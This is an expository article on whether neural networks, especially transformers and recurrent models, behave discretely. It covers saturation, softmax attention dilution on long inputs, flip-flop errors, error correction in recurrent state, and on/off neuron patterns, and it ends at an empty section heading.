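# When neural networks compute in discrete steps and when they do not

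## What it means for a neural network to behave discretely

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the program does well on examples. When a network receives an input such as a sentence, it multiplies and adds numbers and passes them through simple curved functions, layer after layer. The last layer produces an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Every quantity in this calculation is a real number, or a computer's approximation of one, and can vary smoothly. Yet researchers often describe networks as if they were built from switches and logical rules. They say, for example, that a neuron turns on for past-tense verbs or that a component detects that a name has occurred twice.

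Ordinary computers are also continuous underneath. Turing (1950) described machines that jump from one definite state to another, but conceded that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", since everything really moves continuously. A light switch passes through intermediate positions, but people can ignore them for most purposes, so he called it "a convenient fiction" that the switch is always either on or off. Engineers worked hard to make digital computers in which intermediate states can be safely ignored. Nobody did the same for the inside of a trained neural network, so researchers have to measure whether intermediate states can be ignored there, and the answer may differ from one part of a network to the next.

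### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer then produces one new vector per token, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. A fairly small model studied in *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each layer reads from a token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it rather than overwriting it.

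Attention heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes positive weights that sum to one over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens. An MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a table of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second table to return to the size of the residual stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. More generally, an activation is any number or list of numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

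Researchers explain this behaviour in terms of features, circuits and interventions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in the space of activations. In a toy example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so a network that simply adds its features represents "dogs jump" as [2.6, 1.5]. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. In an intervention, the researcher sets an internal activation to a chosen value and records the effect on the output. In 2019, Anthony Bau and colleagues changed one neuron's activation at the word "supported" in a translation network, and the French verb changed from the past tense to the present.

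### Why the talk of switches and rules

Part of the reason is the researchers' goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of thinking about networks, in which training produces "neural algorithms" and different parts of the network carry out the steps. On this view, the researcher's job is to reverse engineer the network, like recovering the design of software from the finished program. Software has definite states, so it is natural to look for them in networks.

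The subject matter also makes a network seem discrete. English grammar requires "a student is" and forbids "a student are", with no intermediate case, so a model that gets this right thousands of times in a row looks as if it has a rule.

A discrete description is very convenient when one is available. Turing gave the example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a lever stops it. A table with six entries gives the next position for every combination of position and lever, and anyone who has the table can predict the wheel for as long as they like. No such table exists for a vector of 1,024 real numbers. Tamkin and colleagues complain that no feature in a continuous network is ever truly off, so all of them are active to varying degrees and the possible interactions multiply. These difficulties are a good reason to hope that networks are discrete, but they aren't evidence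 that networks are.

### A definition

Take some part of a network, and write a(x) for its activation on input x. To say that this part is approximately discrete, one has to fix a small finite set of levels, a map q that sends every activation to one of the levels (normally the nearest), an error bound ε, a set of inputs D, and a behaviour B, meaning some measurable output such as the probability of a certain next token. Let B_q(x) be the behaviour when the researcher replaces a(x) by its level q(a(x)) and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The part is approximately discrete if, for every x in D,

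|B(x) − B_q(x)| ≤ ε.

In words, rounding the activation to a few fixed levels leaves the behaviour as it was, within the stated error, on the stated inputs.

A single sigmoid unit shows how much each choice matters. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An input of 0.5 gives 0.62. If the weights leading into the unit are ten times larger, the input becomes 5 and the output is 0.993. Suppose the levels are 0 and 1, the map chooses the nearer one, and the behaviour is the unit's own output. Rounding then changes the output by 0.38 in the unit with small weights and by 0.007 in the unit with large ones. Only the unit with large weights stays within an error bound of 0.01.

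Whether a unit passes depends on these choices. If the large-weight unit also receives inputs of 0.02, it outputs 0.55 on them, rounding changes that output by 0.45, and the unit fails. If the bound is 0.001, it fails even on the original input. If the only behaviour that matters is whether the output exceeds one half, the small-weight unit also passes, with no error. But if the threshold of the map moves from 0.5 to 0.7, that unit's output of 0.62 becomes 0, which is the wrong answer. With eleven evenly spaced levels and a bound of 0.05, every sigmoid passes whatever its weights, because no number between 0 and 1 is further than 0.05 from a level. The levels must therefore be few, and anyone who reports a result should report how many there were.

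So a claim that a neuron is binary should specify the inputs and which of the model's outputs is being measured. A neuron can be binary on news articles but not on computer code, or binary for the model's top guess but not for its probabilities. The definition also says "for every x", but experimenters usually report an average error over many inputs, which can be low even if rounding causes large errors on a few of them.

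### Three tests

The clustering test takes the least work. It checks whether a part's activations, recorded over many inputs, gather around a few separate levels with few values in between. The substitution test applies the definition directly by replacing the activations with their levels and measuring how much the network's output changes. The restoration test pushes an activation slightly off its level and tracks whether the deviation shrinks or grows over the later steps of the computation.

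It is easy to build systems that pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a unit's activations all lie within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, but a later unit multiplies them by 100. The activations are tightly clustered, but 0.99 and 1.01 differ by 2 after the multiplication, so rounding both to 1 removes a difference that the network may be using. Now suppose the activations spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the next step only checks whether they exceed one half. Rounding them doesn't change the result of that check, so the unit passes the substitution test even though it fails the clustering test.

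Restoration matters once a computation has many steps. Imagine a memory that stores the value 1 and loses 1% at each step. After one step it holds 0.99, and rounding that to 1 makes almost no difference. After 100 steps only 0.37 is left. The value drops below one half at step 69, and from then on the nearest level is 0, so the memory has turned into its opposite. A second memory with the same leak, but with a reset to the nearest level at each step, still holds a 1 after 100 steps or after a million. Over a single step a substitution test cannot distinguish the two. (The leaky memory does keep its zeros, since a stored 0.01 decays towards 0. Restoration can hold at one level and fail at another.)

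Shrinking deviations are also not enough on their own to make a unit behave discretely. A unit that moves halfway towards a target number at each step halves its error each time, but if the target can be any number, the unit has no fixed levels for a rounding map to use.

Small errors accumulate in analog circuits, as they do in a leaky memory. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a text for a course on computer design, describes a chain of blocks that copy or invert an image encoded in continuous voltages. Each block outputs a slightly wrong voltage, and later blocks can't detect the error because that voltage is valid for a slightly different image. The errors add up and the picture blurs. Digital circuits avoid this by treating everything below one threshold as 0 and everything above a higher threshold as 1, with no guarantee about voltages in the "forbidden zone" between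 them. Each device must also meet tighter bounds on its outputs than on its inputs, so a signal that picks up a little noise on the wire is still valid when it arrives, and the next device outputs a clean version. The scheme can also use more than two levels. According to MIT's *The digital abstraction*, a set of worked problems, a three-level device needs three stable regions with high gain between them, which means its response is flat around each level and steep in the gaps.

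A transformer's basic arithmetic includes no such reset. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and an error already in the stream persists unless a later component happens to cancel it or be insensitive to it. The restoration test measures whether later components do either.

Tamkin and colleagues ran something close to a substitution test on whole networks. In their main model of Wikipedia text, they replaced the output of every attention head with the sum of eight vectors from a codebook, a fixed list of 10,000 vectors. Each vector is either in the sum or not. When they retrained the network together with its codebooks, it predicted 46.16% of next tokens correctly, compared with 50.52% for a network fine-tuned on the same text without codebooks. When they froze the network and trained only the codebooks, it predicted 31.22% correctly. The gap between the retrained and frozen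 versions was wider for a small network that had learned to imitate a random machine with 100 states. In the retrained version, 96.39% of transitions were valid, nearly the same as without codebooks, compared with 58.48% in the frozen version.

The retrained networks show that a transformer can do most of its computation through discrete bottlenecks. The frozen networks are better evidence of how the original networks worked, and they performed poorly after the replacement. That result depends on the list of vectors and the rule for choosing among them, and a better list might have done less damage. Even so, the 46% is not evidence that ordinary language models are already discrete inside.

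### Properties that are easy to confuse with discreteness

In a sparse network, few units are active at a time, but those units can still vary in how active they are. A neuron can output zero on 99% of inputs and any value from 0 to 10 on the rest. A network can also be discrete without being sparse, for example if every unit is either fully on or fully off and half of them are on at any moment.

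Whether a unit has a single meaning is separate from whether it behaves discretely. A neuron that responds only to temperature may vary continuously with it, while an on-off neuron may fire for two unrelated topics. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes units with a single meaning rarer, but it does not by itself determine whether the features take discrete values.

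The linear view of features as directions is also compatible with both discrete and continuous features. The direction determines which property the network represents, and the length along it may take only two values or vary continuously. McCoy and colleagues add their concept vectors without weights because they chose settings in which a concept can reasonably be treated as either fully present or fully absent. They note that other methods, such as standard sparse autoencoders, use weighted sums.

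Discrete input tokens may be the easiest thing to mistake for discrete computation. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so it produces only finitely many activations. But that number can be huge, since 50,000 tokens form about 10^47 sequences of length ten. Evidence of symbolic structure can cause the same confusion. McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's internal vectors with the output of an equation that combines a vector for each symbol with a vector for its position, and the behaviour barely changed. For small networks that reverse lists of letters, the output stayed entirely correct on at least 99.98% of test lists in every one of ten runs. This is strong evidence that the vectors have symbolic structure. But the equation builds vectors from the input symbols rather than rounding stray activations to fixed levels, so its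 success leaves open what the network would do with values between those levels.

Finally, computers store every number with finite precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so every network is discrete in this sense, but that doesn't explain how the network computes. Tamkin and colleagues calculated that a vector of 1,024 numbers can carry 16,384 bits of information at 16-bit precision and 4,096 bits at 4-bit precision, compared with 91 bits for eight codes from their codebook.

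### Analog and digital

Philosophers have disagreed about what separates digital from analog representation since well before current neural networks, and their disagreements correspond fairly closely to the tests. In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman called a symbol scheme analog if it is dense, meaning that between any two symbols there is a third. A digital scheme must be differentiated, so that it is possible in principle to tell which symbol a given mark belongs to. If every difference in the length of a line, however small, makes a different symbol, no measurement can be exact enough to identify the symbol on the page. *The Density of Symbol Systems* (Guczalski, 2022) argues that Goodman's definition of density has logical faults and does not apply to symbol systems as he intended, but the contrast has remained influential.

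Lewis, in *Analog and Digital* (1971), objected that an analog representation can be discrete. An analog computer may take in the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms, which the operator sets with either a sliding contact or a switch that adds fixed one-ohm resistors one at a time. The switch makes the representation discrete, but it is still analog because more resistance still stands for a bigger number. For Lewis, a digital representation uses the many combinations of a few quantities that each have few values, as an odometer does. He also required the underlying physical quantity to stay away from the boundaries between values, which amounts to the clustering test. Maley, in *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), goes further and calls the identification of analog with continuous "simply wrong", citing historical analog computers that worked in discrete steps.

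John Haugeland defined digital devices by the restoration test. As Lavagnino recounts in *Digital and Analog Texts*, Haugeland held that a digital device works on data that it can copy perfectly, and that "digital" is "a mundane engineering notion" for coping with noise and drift.

In practice, Lewis's point means that finding discrete levels in a neural network does not amount to finding symbols. A neuron with ten evenly spaced levels that stand for ten sizes would be both discrete and analog, and so would a network with its numbers rounded to 4 bits.

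### Boleda's middle position

The linguist Gemma Boleda argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (2025) that language models support discrete processing, continuous processing, and everything in between. She starts from language, which is rule-like in some places and less clear-cut in others. "A student are" is wrong, but "a group of students are" is acceptable, and no rule decides between "fast" and "swift". A system that handles language well would benefit from both kinds of processing, and she reads the research as showing that models have learned to use both.

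Boleda counts behaviour as near-discrete when a small sub-unit of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. She calls this definition fuzzy, and it sets no condition on levels. Her evidence for the discrete side includes the translation neuron that controls tense, and an attention head in the language model BERT that sharply links the word "its" to the noun it belongs with, across five intervening tokens. Another head in the same model spreads its attention broadly.

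A translator has to write either "a appuyé" or "appuie", whatever value the tense neuron takes, so the output would flip even if the neuron's effect were gradual. The flip therefore doesn't show that the neuron works discretely. One could test this by gradually increasing the neuron's activation and watching whether the probability of the past tense jumps or changes smoothly. The BERT head is closer to being discrete in the stricter sense, because it puts almost all its attention on one token, which makes its attention weights close to 0 or 1.

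Boleda attributes a network's capacity for both graded and discrete behavior to its nonlinear functions. She uses the sigmoid as an example, since its output is graded for inputs near zero and almost binary for inputs far from zero. How often a trained network's values fall on the flat parts of such functions, a condition called saturation, depends on the trained weights and the inputs.

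## Saturation in gates and attention

Large weights make saturation more common, because they push a sigmoid's inputs away from zero and onto the flat parts of its curve. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, takes the idea to its limit. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The saturated network is what that output approaches as one multiplies every weight by an ever larger number ρ:

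sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; ρθ) as ρ → ∞

For a sigmoid unit with an input of 0.5, weights ten times larger already bring the output to 0.993. At ρ = 100 it differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10^−22. Every positive input ends at 1 and every negative input at 0, so the S-shaped curve becomes a step. The tanh function, a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1, becomes a step too. (Functions that saturate on one side only, such as ReLU, do not.)

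Attention also saturates as its scores grow. An attention head gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 3, 3 and 2 give weights of 42%, 42% and 16%. If the scores are ten times larger, the third token's weight falls to 0.002%, and in the limit the top two tokens get exactly half each. A saturated head therefore takes an even average over the highest-scoring tokens and gives the rest no weight. When a single token has the top score, the head copies from that token, which researchers call hard attention. Ordinary attention is called soft because every token gets some weight.

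### Why saturated networks resemble automata

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, at each step. If the hidden state consists of 20 saturated sigmoid units, each either 0 or 1, it has at most 2^20 possible values, about a million. The next state depends only on the current state and the next token, so one could in principle write the whole network down as a table, like the one for Turing's clicking wheel. Such a network is a finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

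Theorists can prove things about automata that are very hard to prove about vectors of real numbers. Merrill collects results for several architectures. The GRU is a recurrent network with gates, which are units whose outputs multiply other signals and so let them through or block them. When saturated, the GRU and the simple recurrent network are equivalent to finite-state automata. They can't check whether a string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because the count may exceed any fixed number of states. The saturated LSTM, another gated network, can do this because its memory cells can add and subtract and so work as counters. Counters aren't enough to match nested brackets of several kinds, because the network must remember the order in which the brackets opened. A recurrent network with a stack can do that. For an input of length n, the saturated GRU has a fixed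 number of bits of memory, the LSTM has on the order of log n, and the stack network has on the order of n.

These theorems are about idealised machines, but in experiments that Merrill cites, trained networks have much the same limits. Unlike simple recurrent networks and GRUs, LSTMs reliably learn to match a's with b's, but they fail on nested brackets of several kinds. A 1992 theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag predicts much less about trained networks. It shows that a recurrent network with unlimited precision and time can simulate any computer by packing an entire memory tape into a few neurons. Merrill doubts that training would ever find such a solution, because the slightest change to the weights would break it.

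A saturated network can still compute quantities with many possible values. An LSTM's counter can hold any whole number. A saturated attention head whose scores are all tied averages over the whole input, so it can compute the fraction of tokens that are a's, for example. The longer the text, the more values that fraction can take.

### Whether training leads to saturation

Researchers noticed early on that the outputs of sigmoid units often gather near their two extremes after training (Baluja, 2018, *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations*). Baluja trained small networks whose units could output only a fixed number of levels. For sorting the points of a checkerboard into two colours, two-level units did as well as smooth tanh units, with 98.4% correct against 97.8% in networks with two layers of 100 units. For reproducing a smooth wavy surface, with 50 units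 per layer, the two-level network's error was about thirty times larger than the tanh network's. Two-level units did poorly when the network had to output a quantity rather than a yes-or-no answer, which is a reason to expect that training won't drive every unit to its extremes.

Merrill reports that Chihiro Shibata and colleagues (2020) found that the gates of LSTM language models trained on ordinary text cluster tightly around discrete values. These gates pass the clustering test, though transformers have largely replaced LSTMs.

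The main historical study of saturation in transformers is *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, by Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020). The norm of a network's parameters is the length of its weight vector. The researchers measured it at 104 points in the training of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. They found that the norm grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps, while the direction of the weight vector settled down. They also proved that if all the weights keep growing at the same rate, the network converges to its saturated version.

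To test how close trained models had come to saturation, they multiplied a model's weights by 1,000, which approximates making them infinitely large. They ran 100 English sentences through the original and the scaled copy and compared the internal vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the similarity was at least 0.9. In RoBERTa, it was 0.94 in the second-to-last layer and 0.65 in the last. Untrained copies scored near 0, apart from T5. Small models that the team trained, with 38 million parameters, reached 1.00. In those trained on newspaper text, most saturated heads attended either to about one token or to about 41, the average number available, so they were either picking out one token or averaging over all of them.

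This is good evidence that training moved these models towards saturation, but weaker evidence that they became saturated. A cosine similarity of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees, and nobody measured how the scaling changed the models' predictions, as a substitution test would. The norm also grows slowly, in proportion to √t, so a thousandfold increase takes a million times as many steps.

The growth seems to come from the geometry of the updates rather than from a pull towards discreteness. Merrill and colleagues found that T5's updates were nearly perpendicular to its weight vector for most of training. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it, and a long series of such steps of equal size gives growth proportional to √t. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, stopped the growth in the team's preliminary tests, but decay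 of the usual strength did not. The norm also levels off if the steps shrink exponentially. The pretrained models here date from 2019 or before, so their figures may not carry over to models trained with other schedules.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

If a recurrent network works like an automaton, it should be possible to recover that automaton from the network. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav are among those who have extracted automata from trained networks. Merrill describes L*, a classic algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a source that answers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate automaton is correct and, if it is not, returns a string on which it is wrong. When the source is a finite automaton, L* finds the smallest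 correct automaton in a manageable number of queries.

Anyone can answer a membership query about a neural network by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder to answer. Merrill cites a 2020 proof that no general procedure can decide whether a recurrent network matches a weighted automaton, which assigns each string a number instead of a yes or no. In practice, one can only search for counterexamples and stop at some point.

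An extracted automaton that agrees with the network on every string tried is a useful summary of the network's behaviour on similar strings, but it doesn't show that the hidden state stays near fixed levels. The leaky memory that loses 1% of its value per step agrees with a one-bit automaton for 68 steps and then disagrees with it.

### How attention spreads out over long inputs

A softmax head can be nearly hard on a short text and very soft on a long one, with no change in its weights. Suppose one token's score is 5 higher than that of every other token, and the text has n tokens. The target's share of the attention is

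1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^−5)

If the target token's attention score is 5 higher than the score of every other token, softmax gives each of the other n − 1 tokens e^−5, or 0.7%, as much weight as the target. The target then gets 60% of the attention at n = 100, 13% at n = 1,000 and 1.5% at n = 10,000. The lead required for the target to get 99% grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, from 9.2 at n = 100 to 13.8 at n = 10,000.

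Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that in any transformer with ordinary softmax attention over its whole input, the share of attention each token gets goes to zero as the input grows. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie within a bounded region. Each layer applies continuous functions and takes weighted averages, which keep the vectors bounded. The attention scores therefore have a fixed maximum and minimum, however long the text is. If δ is the gap between them, no token in a text of n tokens can get more than e^δ/n of the attention, which goes to zero as n grows.

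How soon this matters depends on the gap δ. The team fed Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap in every head. It averaged 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. A head with a gap of 5.69 that attends over 4,000 tokens can give at most 7% of its attention to any one of them, even if all the others are tied for the lowest score. The typical head in these models was therefore far from hard attention on a single token at that length. But the widest gap was 14.78 in the 2B model, which is enough to give one token 99.8% of the attention, and 32.74 in the 7B model. Some heads could therefore be close to discrete at lengths where most can't.

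Veličković and colleagues suggest that the gaps between scores stay modest because, once a head is sharp on the training texts, the softmax is nearly flat and leaves almost no gradient to push the scores further apart. Saturation therefore tends to stop at the level the training lengths required. Researchers usually inspect heads on inputs like those in training, where the heads look sharp, so a claim that a head "picks out" a token needs a stated range of lengths.

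To see the effect on behaviour, the team trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set, using training sets of at most 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

Some researchers sharpen the scores as the input grows by multiplying them by log n. If the lead of 5 at n = 100 grows in proportion to log n, it reaches 10 at n = 10,000, and the target gets 69% of the attention instead of 1.5%. Veličković and colleagues tried an adaptive temperature, which multiplies the scores by a larger factor when attention is more spread out. Applied to the trained network, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and from 12.4% to 14.0% on the largest sets. When the team fine-tuned Gemma 2B with this adjustment, the gains were larger and appeared on nearly all of thirty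 algorithmic tasks.

The gain in the small network is limited because sharpening helps only if the right item has the highest score. With thousands of items, a wrong one often scores highest, and sharpening then gives it even more weight. The team calls its remedy ad hoc and would prefer architectures that rely less on softmax. The proof doesn't apply to heads that attend only within a fixed window, or to attention whose weights needn't sum to one.

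Spread-out attention isn't always harmful. A head that computes an average is supposed to spread its attention across tokens. When a head is meant to pick out one token, spreading shrinks that token's contribution, but if the other tokens contribute nothing to the head's output, the direction stays the same and a later normalisation step can restore the size.

### Rare errors in storing one bit

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, turned it into a test for language models. Each sequence contains write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a read, the correct bit is the one that followed the latest write. In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. They trained transformers on 512-symbol sequences in which about 80% of the instructions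 were ignore, then tested them on sparse sequences with 98% ignore instructions and dense ones with 10%. Each test set had over 300,000 read predictions.

Nearly all the models made no errors on new sequences like those in their training data. The models made scattered errors on the sparse and dense sequences, at rates that varied widely with the random seed alone. The team trained 10,625 transformers, varying their size, settings and regularisation, but none of these changes reliably removed the errors. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best, but even then only 6 of 25 runs were free of detected errors. A one-layer LSTM trained for a twentieth as many steps made no errors in any of its 100 runs.

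The transformers had the capacity for the task, since Liu and colleagues proved that two layers with one head each are enough. In their construction, attention approximately finds the latest write, and an MLP then rounds the result to a discrete value.

A toy calculation shows how such a design can fail rarely. Suppose a head averages the n bits it attends to, with a score lead of 5 for the right one, and a later unit rounds the average to 0 or 1. The other bits are random. At n = 100, the right bit has 60% of the weight, so rounding always gives the right answer. At n = 1,000, it has 13%, and rounding gives the wrong answer only when the other bits lean strongly the other way, about once in a million cases. At n = 10,000, this happens about 7% of the time. An experimenter who tested this unit at n = 1,000 on a few thousand examples would conclude that it stores a bit perfectly.

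*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, attributes the transformers' failures to this dilution of attention. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, though. When Liu and colleagues penalized spread-out attention during training, errors fell about tenfold, but the sharpened heads sometimes put nearly all their weight on the wrong write. They also proved that in a simple one-layer model that represents position as a steadily growing number, even hard attention fails on long enough inputs unless one combination of weights is exactly zero. If that combination is positive, the most recent token eventually outscores a distant write, and if it is negative, an old write eventually outscores a newer one. *TRA* (2025), which proposes a modified attention mechanism, also attributes failures on long inputs to a conflict between a token's meaning and its position.

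The result of the restoration test therefore depends on which error the experimenter looks for. A transformer looks up the stored bit afresh at each read instead of carrying it forward step by step, so there is no gradual decay to correct. Rounding in a later layer removes small deviations, which counts as restoration under the test. But rounding moves a value to the nearest level, and if attention has gone to the wrong place, the nearest level is the wrong bit. The unit then outputs a clean 0 where it should output a clean 1. Tests on small perturbations would miss this error, and so would an average error over typical inputs.

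### Correcting errors in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks do carry their state forward, so the restoration test applies directly to them. The test has become relevant again because several recent architectures replace some or all attention with fast recurrent layers. In many of these layers, such as those of Mamba, the update is affine, meaning that for a given token the new state is Ah + b, where h is the old state and A and b don't depend on h. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that such a layer can't both preserve its stored states exactly and correct errors between them.

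For the core of the proof, suppose a sequence of tokens should leave the memory unchanged, and let c₀ and c₁ be the vectors that stand for 0 and 1. Then Ac₀ + b = c₀ and Ac₁ + b = c₁. Subtracting gives A(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀, so the update leaves any displacement along the line from c₀ to c₁ unchanged. A state that has drifted a tenth of the way towards the wrong value stays there, and further drift adds to the error. Neuroscientists call such a line a line attractor if states off it are drawn back to it. To pull states back to both ends, the update has to respond differently near c₀ and c₁, as a saturating unit can.

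The team trained networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000, counting a length as passed if accuracy was at least 90%. On the hardest of the three main tasks, tracking the order of three shuffled objects, a simple tanh network passed at 1,000 tokens. Two-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet and KDA, two newer affine designs, passed only up to 200, and Mamba never learned the task. When the team added noise to the hidden state at step 20, the tanh network shrank it to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. Mamba also shrank the noise, but through a general decay that also shrinks the differences between stored states.

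Two further results complicate the link between saturation and restoration. Networks with ReLU, which never levels off for positive inputs, also passed at 1,000, so correction doesn't require units that are flat at both ends. One affine network with two layers passed at 1,000 as well. In its one-layer version, which passed at 500, injected noise grew enormously, but the distances between stored states grew along with it. The ratio of the spread within each stored state to the distance between states predicted failure, and models typically failed when the two became about equal.

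Chung and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover transformers, which have no hidden state of this kind. Their transformer learned the two easier tasks at length 60, failed on them at 100, and never learned to track the shuffled objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where accuracy is perfect up to about the training length and drops steeply beyond it. A leaky memory can fail just as abruptly, so we can't tell from the steep drop whether the states inside are discrete.

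## On and off states in individual neurons

A sigmoid unit can saturate at both ends, so large weights can make it act like an on-off switch. The neurons in a transformer's MLPs usually can't saturate at both ends, because their activation functions are flat on only one side. The simplest of these functions is ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. If z is negative, the output is exactly 0 and small changes in z don't affect it. If z is positive, the output equals z, with no upper limit.

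A ReLU neuron therefore has an off state but no single on state. An error of 0.1 in z has no effect on the output at z = −3, but changes it by 0.1 at z = 3. Larger weights don't create a single on state. Multiplying the weights by ten pushes a sigmoid's output towards its maximum of 1, but raises a ReLU output of 0.5 to 5.

Many language models use smooth versions of ReLU, which are known to work better according to *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026). GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish is z/(1 + e^(−z)). Both are almost equal to z for large positive z, but they are only nearly flat for negative z. GELU is −0.004 at z = −3, dips to −0.17 near z = −0.75, and returns to 0 at z = 0. Swish dips to −0.28. A GELU neuron that is "off" may therefore still add a small negative amount to the residual stream.

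### Gated neurons

Llama and OLMo, two families of open models, use SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums instead of one. With g for the gate sum and u for the other, the activation is

Swish(g) × u

If g = 2, the activation is 5.3 when u = 3 and −5.3 when u = −3. If g = −10, the activation is almost 0 for any moderate u. When g is mildly negative, the activation is a small fraction of u with the sign reversed, so g = −1 and u = −3 give +0.8. When g is large and positive, the activation is roughly g times u, so doubling both g and u roughly quadruples it.

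"On" can therefore mean strongly positive or strongly negative, and "off" can mean a shut gate or a u near zero. Gerstner and Schütze built a tool that records each of the four sign combinations of g and u separately, and ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text. One neuron in the last layer has output weights that promote the word "again". Its gate value g was positive and u was negative on 67.7% of tokens, typically before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". This is unexpected because the neuron's two sets of input weights are similar, which should give g and u the same sign most of the time.

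The neuron's clearest link to "again" appeared when both sums were negative, which happened on 17.3% of tokens. The largest of these activations often came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for example after "once". They never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. Labelling the neuron "off" whenever its gate was negative, or looking only at its strongest activations, would have missed them.

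### How patterns of neurons select linear maps

Even if single neurons are only half switches, a layer of ReLU neurons has an exact discrete description of a kind. On a given input, each neuron is either on or off. The neurons that are off contribute nothing, and the ones that are on pass their sums through unchanged. With D for a grid of zeros with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on, the layer computes

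W_out · D · (W_in x + b_in) + b_out

As long as the pattern D stays the same, this is an affine map of x, with fixed weights and a fixed constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved that in a large class of deep networks, the whole network acts as one affine map for a given input. The result is exact when the activation functions are convex and piecewise linear, such as ReLU, and approximate for other functions.

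A network with one input and two neurons shows what the patterns do:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

Each on/off pattern of the two neurons gives a different straight line. When x is below 0, both neurons are off and y = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, only one is on and y = x. When x is above 1, both are on and y = 2 − x.

The output stays continuous when a neuron switches, because a ReLU neuron contributes exactly zero at the point where it turns on. Only the slope changes there. For example, y is 0.999 at both x = 0.999 and x = 1.001. The on/off pattern determines which formula the network applies, but not the value it returns. For x between 0 and 1, the pattern is always "on, off", while y takes every value from 0 to 1.

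*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes explaining networks in terms of these patterns. The inputs that share a pattern fill a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope, as *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) also proves. Black and colleagues write each pattern as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each neuron. They argue against relying on directions alone because the strength of an activation can change its meaning. When they scaled up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier, without changing their direction, the classifier's output changed to "cheetah". The larger values had pushed some later neurons above their thresholds and others below them.

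A layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons allows at most 2^3072 on/off patterns, a number with 925 digits. Many of those can't occur, but far too many remain to list. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring polytopes to have similar maps and similar meanings, so they look for groups of polytopes rather than single ones. They concede that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, and that using them will be justified only if they predict more. Polytopes also differ from plateaus, regions where the output hardly changes, because the output can vary steeply inside a polytope.

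Current transformers fit this description less well. GELU and Swish have no sharp corners, so the map changes gradually from one polytope to the next. A gated neuron multiplies two sums that both depend on x, so even with a ReLU gate the map inside each region would be quadratic instead of affine.

### Binary routing in GPT-2 Small

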